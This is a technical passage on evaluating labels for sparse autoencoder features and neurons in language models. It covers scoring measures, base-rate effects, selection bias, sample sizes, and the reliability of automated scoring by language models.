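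Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with higher sensitivity when more features were active and lower sensitivity in wider autoencoders. The studies may disagree because they used different tests. A paraphrase changes the wording, and some rare features may respond to wording. The GPT-2 study also averaged the model's activity over each text before looking for active features, whereas Tian and colleagues looked at individual tokens. The clear decline in GPT-2 was limited to rare features, while Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features that passed their filter. Neither result establishes how many active features an autoencoder should have.

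### Finding the cause of a miss

We can tell a bad label from a bad feature by testing the feature on texts that fit its label and on new texts modelled on the examples that activate it. The hypothetical "cooking" feature from earlier missed 40 of 200 cooking texts. If it fires on nearly all the new texts, the feature is reliable and the label is probably too broad. Reading the 40 misses might show that most are about drinks, so "preparing food" would be a better name. If the feature also misses many of the new texts, a different label won't help much, because people can't distinguish the texts it misses from those it fires on.

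But the test without a label can overlook absorption. A math feature that never fires on algebra will have no algebra among its 15 snippets. The language model will probably write no algebra either, so the feature will get a high score. The score is defensible, because "mathematics other than algebra" accurately describes when the feature fires. But the feature adds m, the direction for mathematics in general, to the reconstruction, so its input and output need different names.

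Detecting when a feature fails to fire on its concept requires texts that contain the concept and evidence that the model represented the concept when it read them. For that evidence, Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe trained to recognise first letters. If the probe detects that "short" starts with S but the S feature doesn't fire, the information was available and the autoencoder put it elsewhere. If the probe also fails, the model may not have represented the concept at that point, so the missed activation may not be a fault in the feature.

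The next step is to see which other features are active on the missed texts. If a second feature fires on them according to a simple rule, such as whether a word is capitalized, the concept has probably split. If the active feature is for one word or subtopic and its direction overlaps with the general concept's, absorption is more likely. In a TopK autoencoder, it also helps to check the missing feature's score before the selection. A positive score just below the cutoff suggests competition from other features.

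### One name for several features

When a concept is split across several features, naming the group may make more sense than naming any one feature. Anthropic found that other features often covered passages the original features had missed. One of these other features fired close to the word "brain". Anthropic concluded that one feature's sensitivity doesn't show how well the whole autoencoder captures a concept.

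*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose such groups of features automatically, using image models and pictures that people had annotated with attributes. The procedure picks the feature that best matches an attribute, sets aside the pictures it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when another feature would no longer improve F1. A group counts as active if any of its features fires. These groups consistently matched the annotations better than single features did.

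The "any member" rule is right for the two L features, since each covers cases the other misses. It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' own example, in which "striped belly" splits into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Under this rule, a bird with striped wings and a plain belly would also activate the group. Requiring both features to fire would be better, although the same bird could still cause a false alarm if its belly is visible. Zhang and colleagues define groups in this stricter way and prove that even these groups can't isolate every concept. With standard ReLU features, if the group fires on two patterns of activity, it also fires on every mixture in between, whether or not the mixture belongs to the concept.

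Under the "any member" rule, adding a feature can raise both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate but can't lower either. Ten features with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent each could have a combined rate of up to 1 percent. At that rate, if the concept occurs in one text in a thousand, there would be about ten false alarms for every true case. Searching through combinations of features also makes chance matches more likely, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that the same search gets with an untrained autoencoder.

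A group of features can reasonably be named after the concept if each member catches cases that the others miss and the group remains precise on new texts. The two L features are a good example. With absorption, the group could become unwieldy, because "starts with S" might need a separate member for "short" and for every other word that has its own feature. A probe may be simpler if the aim is just to detect the concept, and no autoencoder in the first-letter experiments performed as well as the probe.

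Naming a group of features doesn't mean the name fits each one. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a feature that fires on every picture of a tiger also fires on cars. Groups may also be unstable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when researchers changed a text's meaning in controlled ways, the changes in which features were active didn't match the changes in meaning as people understand it. Anthropic couldn't account for all the clear cases of the concepts it studied, even by combining several interpretable features, so the autoencoder may have failed to capture some of Claude 3 Sonnet's information about them.

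## Which number should sum up the match?

Increasing precision tends to lower sensitivity, for example when someone raises a feature's threshold. But someone choosing among ten labels for a feature, or ten thousand features for a concept, needs one number to rank them by. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such measures, and which labels come out as right depends a good deal on the measure used.

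### Six measures

Each measure compares two vectors that have one entry for each of the n texts in a test set. The activation vector a holds the feature's activation on each text, and the concept vector c holds a 1 if the text has the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. F1 and intersection over union also need a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. A hit is a text with the concept where the feature fires, a miss is a text with the concept where it doesn't, and a false alarm is a text without the concept where it fires.

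- F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). This is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is low.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses). Of all the texts with the concept, a firing or both, this is the share with both.
- Pearson correlation = (1/n) Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c), where ā and c̄ are the means and σ_a and σ_c the standard deviations. It is 1 if activation follows the concept exactly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
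- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, = P(a_i > a_j) + ½ P(a_i = a_j), where text i has the concept and text j doesn't. It is the chance that activation puts a random pair of such texts in the right order, with ties counting half.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) · p_j. This is the average precision that Puri and colleagues used.
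- Mean activation difference = (mean of a_i where c_i = 1) − (mean of a_i where c_i = 0). It is in units of activation, so features on different scales need rescaling before anyone compares them.

The hypothetical cooking feature from earlier had 160 hits, 98 false alarms and 40 misses in 10,000 texts. If each firing counts as an activation of 1, its F1 is 0.70, its IoU 0.54, its correlation 0.70, its AUC 0.90, its AUPRC 0.50 and its mean difference 0.79. Its accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly, is 98.6 percent, only slightly higher than the 98 percent a feature would get by never firing.

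F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The other measures can rank the same labels differently.

Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between their Arabic-script feature and their script formula over 40 million tokens. They chose correlation because it reflects both kinds of error and the strength of activation. When a concept is rare and a feature is simply on or off, the correlation is close to √(precision × sensitivity). The feature's precision is 81 percent, so a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 68 percent. This is only a rough estimate, since the real activations vary in strength. By the same approximation, 0.74 could also come from perfect precision and 55 percent sensitivity, or the reverse, so you can't tell from the correlation alone which kind of mistake a feature makes.

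### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron for pets. The six test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

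Of the three measures, only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than every other label. Precision is the same for "pet" and "animal", because every picture that makes the neuron fire shows an animal. Sensitivity is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues' version of this table swaps the names of the first two columns. They define "precision" and "recall" as Huang and colleagues do, treating the neuron's firing as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. They also call the formula above "inverse AUC" and use "AUC" for the version that runs in the opposite direction.

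Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that any measure should pass. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept vector and changes each 1 to a 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted how often it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale where the measure's full range is 1. They used units from image models and two sizes of GPT-2, and simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by that much more than 90 percent of the time, for both real and simulated neurons.

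Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means), F1, IoU and one version of AUPRC. The table gives results for the real units under the detector's names. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons of known function.

| Measure | Fell with half the labels | Fell with twice the labels | Score on known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
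| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, label predicts firing | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| AUPRC, activation predicts concept | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
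| Correlation, top and random examples | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The 46 percent for sensitivity is close to the 50 percent expected by chance, because removing labels at random leaves a random half of the cases, and the feature may do slightly better or worse on that half.

Random deletions aren't much like the mistakes people make when they name things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier, replacing the right category with a real subcategory or broader category. All five measures still detected the change more than 90 percent of the time.

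### Why AUC and accuracy fail on rare concepts

Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 100 texts about pets in a set of 100,000, and someone labels it "dogs". Half of the 100 texts are about dogs and the rest are about cats, so the label's precision is 0.5, its F1 is 0.67 and its correlation is about 0.71. But its AUC is 0.99975, because AUC compares each dog text with all 99,950 other texts, and the feature's activation is the same on only the 50 cat texts and lower on the other 99,900. Accuracy is also high, at 99.95 percent, because it counts those 99,900 texts as correct.

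In the simulations, the two measures always detected both changes when the concept occurred in at least 1% of inputs. At 0.1%, AUC never detected the missing labels. Sparse autoencoder features are often even rarer, so an AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence for a narrow label.

Correlation can also fail if the sample is wrong. To save money, many studies score a label on a mix of the feature's top-activating examples and random ones. Oikarinen et al. tried 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random inputs. If a concept occurs in one text in a thousand and its label is twice as broad as it should be, the texts that would show the error are also one in a thousand, so 25 random texts include one only about 2.5 percent of the time. In the simulation, the score fell in 2.7 percent of trials. With so few random texts, the test mostly measures whether the label fits the top examples, and a very broad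 label always does. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both used a rank-based version of this score when they had language models predict activations from labels.

### Neurons whose function is known

Passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure picks out the right label, using neurons whose function is known, mostly in the output layers of classifiers and of GPT-2. An output neuron for "zebra", for example, should get the label "zebra". They scored every pairing of neuron and label with each measure and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On this test, a perfect measure would get 1 and guessing would get almost 0.

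Correlation did best, with 0.88. It probably beat F1 partly because it uses the strength of each activation, whereas F1 depends on a threshold that may suit some neurons better than others. Cosine similarity came close, but its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, even though this doesn't change what the neurons respond to. The other measures' scores didn't change.

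The two versions of AUPRC performed very differently. The version that did well ranks inputs by how clearly they show the concept and checks whether the neuron fires on the highest-ranked ones. The more familiar version ranks inputs by activation, as Puri and colleagues did, and scored only 0.69. It was also borderline in the extra-labels test, failing only when the concept occurred in half the inputs. Its weaker results may be partly due to the fact that a useless feature gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate, which favors common concepts when you compare labels.

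These results support using correlation to choose between labels on a single test set. They are less direct evidence for sparse autoencoder features, because they come from output neurons, which have unusually clear functions. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against relying on this ranking too heavily.

### The same feature at another base rate

Measures that work well for rare concepts also depend on how rare the concept is. For example, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 might be tested once on a balanced set and once on a set where the concept occurs in one text in a thousand.

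| Measure | Concept in half the texts | Concept in 1 text in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 95% |

In 100,000 texts of the second kind, 100 have the concept and the feature fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 5 percent of the other 99,900, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Someone reading the texts it fires on would find the concept in about one of every 56, even though the feature and its AUC are the same in both columns.

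To see what 90 percent precision would take, solve the precision formula for the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × base rate × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − base rate))

= 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0001

The feature could fire on at most one in 10,000 texts without the concept, but it fires on 500 times that many. Improving its sensitivity would hardly help, because even if it caught every text with the concept, its precision would still be under 2 percent.

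If a paper reports only an F1 of 0.92 from a balanced test, readers cannot work out how the feature would perform where the concept is rarer or more common. With the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, they can calculate precision for any base rate, provided the texts without the concept are similar to those in the test. *SynthSAEBench* reports precision and sensitivity alongside F1, so readers can at least see whether a low score comes from missed cases or false alarms.

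### Choosing and testing on the same texts

When a feature is picked for its high score in a search, like those Jørgensen and Hansen kept, that score is probably too high, because the search selects for luck as well as quality.

Suppose 100 features all have a true sensitivity of 80 percent and someone tests each on the same 50 texts. If their errors are independent, the best one will typically score 92 or 94 percent. On 50 new texts, that feature should score about 80 percent.

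Features with no connection to the concept can also pass by chance. Suppose someone keeps every feature that fires on all five prompts about a topic and on none of five other prompts. A feature that fires on 30 percent of prompts for unrelated reasons has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of passing, so about four out of 10,000 such features would pass. Using ten prompts of each kind would almost certainly remove them all.

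Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a limit on the error. They consider one neuron and many candidate labels, but the same argument works for one concept and many features. If you measure the sensitivity of K candidates on m texts that have the concept, then with 95 percent confidence every estimate is within this distance of the truth:

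√( ln(2K / 0.05) / (2m) )

With 200 texts, the margin is about 10 percentage points for one candidate and about 18 for the best of 10,000. Getting back to 10 points would take about 700 texts, or 200 new texts used only to test the chosen candidate, because K is 1 again once the choice is fixed. The formula allows for the worst case, so the actual error will usually be smaller.

A recent physics paper is a good example of keeping the two steps apart. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a model trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They divided a million events into five sets that don't overlap:

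| Use | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the autoencoder | 75% |
| Checking its reconstructions | 10% |
| Finding candidate features | 7% |
| Testing those candidates | 6% |
| Testing their effects on the model | 2% |

They ranked the autoencoder's 1,024 features on the discovery set, then tested the chosen ones on new events without changing the selection or any threshold. One feature, for bright events with little sign of noise, had an AUC of 0.913 on the discovery set and 0.911 on the test set. Another, for events dominated by less reliable signals, went from 0.832 to 0.840. Each set had about 60,000 to 70,000 events, so chance was unlikely to inflate the discovery scores much, and the test results confirm that it didn't.

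Testing on new events doesn't rule out luck in the autoencoder's random starting point. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained the autoencoder three more times from different starting points. The bright-event feature had a counterpart each time, with test AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00. The other feature had counterparts in two of the new autoencoders, with an AUC of about 0.75, and none in the third. That feature is real in the original autoencoder, but the evidence that the model generally yields such a feature is much weaker.

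A held-out test also doesn't help if the autoencoder never learned the concept. Klotz and colleagues searched for a feature that matched "purple underparts" in a collection of bird pictures. None of the four pictures they retrieved with the matched feature showed a bird with purple underparts. They attributed this to the data having too few such birds for the autoencoder to learn from.

### How many texts are enough?

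The number of texts in a test set can be a misleading guide to how reliable the measures are, because precision is calculated only from texts where the feature fires, and sensitivity only from texts that contain the concept. If a concept occurs once in a thousand texts, a test set of 10,000 contains about ten cases, and missing one more of them lowers the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

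Yan and colleagues simulated a concept this rare and found that estimates of sensitivity and AUC converged much more slowly than estimates of precision and IoU. Estimates of accuracy converged fastest, but accuracy is nearly useless for a rare concept.

Researchers can collect extra examples of a rare concept without distorting the result if they correct for it afterward. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge labels for neurons in two image models. They oversampled pictures that strongly activated the neuron and that a classifier that takes little compute rated as likely to show the concept. They then weighted each picture by its chance of selection under random sampling divided by its actual chance, so a picture they were 50 times more likely to pick counted for one fiftieth as much. This method matched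 the accuracy of random sampling with about 30 times fewer judgements.

The best of the five labeling methods compared had an average correlation of only 0.19. The Arabic feature's 0.74 is much higher, but Bricken and colleagues had picked an easy case, while these neurons were chosen at random. Mistakes by the raters probably also lowered the scores. In a trial run, raters were wrong 13 percent of the time. At that rate, if 10 pictures in 10,000 showed the concept, a single rater would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

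False alarms need the largest samples, at least when the feature has to be precise on a rare concept. Suppose it stays silent on all n texts without the concept. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate f that is compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 / n

| Clean negatives, no false alarms | The false-alarm rate is probably below |
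|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a feature activates on none of 100 negatives, this only shows that its false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a base rate of one in a thousand, its precision could still be as low as 3 percent. Supporting a claim of 90 percent precision takes about 30,000 negatives with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one.

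The researcher can run the feature on a random sample of 30,000 texts from wherever it will be used, and needs to read only the texts on which it fires. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the sample would contain about 30 real cases, and a feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 would fire on about 27 of them. The researcher has to exclude these real cases before counting false alarms, so the result depends on recognising the concept reliably in a few dozen texts.

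## Can a language model be trusted to do the checking?

A person can read a few dozen texts for one feature, but the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 2,800 working years. Researchers therefore leave most of the checking to language models, as they already do with the labeling.

One language model, the explainer, writes a label from texts on which the feature fires. Another, the scorer, gets the label and some new texts, without the activations, and predicts where the feature fires. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the label's score. A low score can come from a feature with no single clear meaning, a bad label, a weak scorer or an odd choice of texts, and the score alone doesn't show which.

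### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. The feature does not fire on "bus stop", so its sensitivity under that label is low. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because the feature also fires on "stop" after "won't", which lowers its precision.

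The oldest scoring procedure is simulation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for neurons in GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. The scorer uses the explanation to predict an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the explanation is "the verb 'stop'", a good prediction for "Don't stop at the bus stop" is high on the first "stop" and zero everywhere else.

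Suppose the test set is ten texts of 64 tokens. The feature fires on "stop" five times, three times after "don't" and twice after "won't". "Stop" occurs once more in another context, where the feature doesn't fire. If every activation is 0 or 1 and the scorer applies each label perfectly, the right label scores 1. The narrow label predicts three of the five firings and scores 0.77. The broad label predicts all five but also predicts a firing on the sixth "stop", so it scores 0.91. Without the sixth "stop", the broad label would also score 1.

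*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) proposed several procedures that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts, five at a time, and picks the ones that activate the feature. It should pick "Please don't stop the music" and leave out a line from a recipe. The scorer doesn't have to find the activating token, so the label "the words 'don't' and 'won't'" would score well even though it describes the wrong words.

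Fuzzing catches that mistake. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. A correct mark on "stop" doesn't fit "the words 'don't' and 'won't'", so the scorer will reject it, which lowers the label's score. But fuzzing doesn't catch the broad label, "the word 'stop'". Every correct mark is on "stop" and the incorrect ones are on other words, so this label gets a perfect score.

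The scores can differ widely for the same feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the label, but the label was too vague to predict which sentences would activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing search parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part of the address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

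Cost is the main reason to prefer the newer procedures. Paulo and colleagues estimated that using Llama 3.1 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. For 34 million features, that is about $200,000 for detection and at least $1.2 million for simulation. Prices have since fallen a great deal, but simulation still needs several times as much text.

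### Random texts and near misses

How well detection catches a broad label depends on the negatives, the texts that don't activate the feature. Suppose 60 percent of the firings on "stop" follow "don't", the rest follow "won't", and one random text in 500 contains "stop" in another context. The table gives a perfect scorer's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts it accepts and the share of negatives it rejects. The near misses all contain "stop" in other contexts.

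| Label | Random negatives | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 99.9% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |

With random negatives, the broad label is practically as good as the right one. With near misses, it does no better than guessing.

EleutherAI tried this on real features, replacing the random texts with ones that strongly activated the ten features whose directions were most similar to that of the tested feature. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance. The labels are probably better than this result suggests, because some of the supposed negatives may have activated the tested feature too. Similar features often fire on the same texts, and EleutherAI didn't remove the overlap. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using, for its harder negatives, only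 texts on which a similar feature fires and the tested one doesn't. It reports scores for random and harder negatives separately. It also has two models, Qwen and Mistral, score each other's labels, so neither has to interpret its own wording.

Sometimes a label fits a feature well but fits many others too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 features in one published collection share the label "plural nouns". It proposes testing a label on pairs of texts, one that activates the labeled feature and one that activates another feature that fires on similar texts. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge says the label fits the first text better. The label "plural nouns" would do badly on this test even if it had a high detection score.

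Fuzzing has its own problem with easy negatives, because the marks can reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. A rule that counted the marked tokens and ignored the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.905, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had originally scored the runs. The models may not have been counting marks, but a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the label is good.

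Researchers also use the word "fuzzing" for different tests. EleutherAI used only activating texts and marked the tokens correctly in five out of seven, so a scorer that always output "yes" would be right 71 percent of the time. This baseline matters because EleutherAI's scorer was very poor at recognising incorrect marks. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses correctly marked activating texts for half the examples, activating texts with the wrong tokens marked for a quarter, and negatives with random marks for the remaining quarter.

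### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI, where they worked, acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To test whether these top labels were right, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that they counted above that score.

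For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They measured sensitivity as the share of these sentences on which the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large collection of text for passages on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the label. They also checked the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote by hand, found more than 95 percent valid, and removed the mistaken and ambiguous ones.

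Average sensitivity was 64 percent, average precision was 50 percent, and the average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels did capture something about their neurons, but they were far from describing all and only the texts that activated the neurons. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words did not fire on "magenta".

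Among these neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one of 0.8. This doesn't prove that simulation scores are useless, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate with F1. The scores came from ten texts per neuron, half of them top-activating, which is too few to expose most labels that are too broad.

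This audit describes neurons and labels from 2023. Most researchers have since moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which Paulo and colleagues found to score significantly higher. They have also changed how they present the examples. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tokens with a number after each. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) instead gave the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This raised the average simulation score from 0.17 to 0.21 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

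The choice of examples can matter more. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on "buffer" but also on "buff" and "Buffy". A label based on its top examples covered only buffers that separate or protect things, and its detection accuracy was 74 percent. A label based on examples from the whole activation range included the other words and reached 93 percent. But for a feature about food, the label from the top examples scored 89 percent, while the wider sample led the explainer to write a vague description of prepositions and articles, which scored 54 percent. On average, the wider samples gave better scores.

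So the audit's figures shouldn't be applied to current feature labels. But better methods haven't made labels reliable in general. Only 16 percent of the names in Shen's 2026 test passed.

### How much of a score belongs to the feature?

Researchers also use these scores to compare kinds of autoencoder. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, partly because their features have higher detection and fuzzing scores. Comparing scores across papers requires assuming that another team's test would have given about the same result.

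van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this assumption on two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time: the dataset (four versions), the random draw of activating texts from which the explainer wrote the label (five), the explainer (two), or the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They then computed the intraclass correlation:

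ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much the same feature's score changes from one version of the procedure to the next. An ICC of 1 means that all the variance comes from stable differences between features. At 0.2, a fifth of it does, and the rest comes from the change in procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues consider an ICC below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus. The last column is the measure that Puri and colleagues used.

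| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, but drawing new texts from the same dataset changed the scores almost completely. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variables. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 across these draws, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

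The dataset results are harder to interpret, because a feature for computer code may rightly get a different score on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is less likely to explain the difference.

A separate analysis compared the effects of the four choices and the autoencoder's design on the scores, leaving out differences between features. The design accounted for at most 3 percent of the variance due to these five factors in seven of eight cases, and 15 percent in the other, detection on Apertus. A difference between two papers' scores is therefore weak evidence that one autoencoder is better, unless both papers used the same procedure.

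These results partly depend on the set-up. Detection used only ten activating texts and ten negatives per feature, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features within a draw. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, which should give steadier scores. Fuzzing scores averaged 0.51 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so there was little signal for repeated tests to reproduce. The median fuzzing score in Paulo and colleagues' work was 0.76.

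Something also seems to have raised or lowered the scores in a draw together. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although chance differences should largely cancel out over more than 200 features. The draws ranked in the same order by average score for Apertus. Such a shift lowers the ICC without changing which features rank highest. But the rankings were also unstable. For simulation, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

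Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws before interpreting any scores. They suggest requiring an ICC of at least 0.5 and at least twice the overlap between top features expected by chance. The check takes few resources and would have caught the problems with simulation here. They didn't vary the scorer, so the real instability across papers could be greater.

### Agreement between language models and people

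A steady score can still be wrong if the scorer misreads the texts. Most comparisons with people are encouraging. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fit a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *RouterInterp* (2026) labels the components that direct text to different parts of a model. In its small comparison, two people and a language model judged the same examples independently, and the language model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other.

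*C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The first figure sounds better than the second because two judges who usually say no will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, which *RouterInterp* also reports, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges each say no to 90 percent of texts, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 90 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

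Human ratings also have limits as a standard. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human studies check only whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most, so they don't test sensitivity. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues found that people preferred higher-scoring labels, but GPT-4 was still worse than people at simulating activations.

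Automated scores can also be too low. Tian and colleagues looked at eight randomly chosen features that fired reliably on new texts resembling their examples but had automated scores of 0.6 or less. Most seemed interpretable when people read the examples. The labels may have been poor, or the scorer may have failed to apply them.

Language models have improved greatly since most of these comparisons, and a current one will probably make fewer reading mistakes than GPT-4 did in 2023. For a common, clear-cut concept, it is probably a good enough judge of individual texts. But how much its score means still depends on which texts it was given. Even a perfect reader gave the label "the word 'stop'" a score of 99.9 percent when the negatives were random.

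### What a published score should come with

Van der Ben and colleagues ask papers to report the dataset, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. The problems with negatives, marks and scorers call for a few additions. To compare a score with one from another paper, readers need:

- the dataset, the length of the texts, and the number of activating texts per feature, including which part of the activation range they came from;
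- the number and source of the negatives, with separate scores for random texts and near misses;
- for fuzzing, the mix of correct and incorrect marks, and whether the number of marks gives away the answer;
- the names, versions and prompts of both the explainer and the scorer;
- the exact measure, such as balanced accuracy or correlation, and the score that a randomly chosen label gets on the same test;
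- the number of independent draws, with the ICC or another measure of how much each feature's score changes between them;
- the scorer's agreement with people, reported separately for texts that fit the label and texts that don't.

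## Does the feature track the concept or the words that usually come with it?

Even a perfect judge can approve the wrong name if a concept and its usual vocabulary nearly always occur together. Models that write out their reasoning often backtrack, which means abandoning one plan for another, and they tend to mark it with the word "wait". *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of backtracking without the word, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and an example of the word without backtracking, "Please wait by the entrance".

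Ordinary test data may contain few sentences like these. Suppose a test set has 100 passages with backtracking and 100 without:

| | Contains "wait" | Doesn't contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 90 | 10 |
| No backtracking | 2 | 98 |

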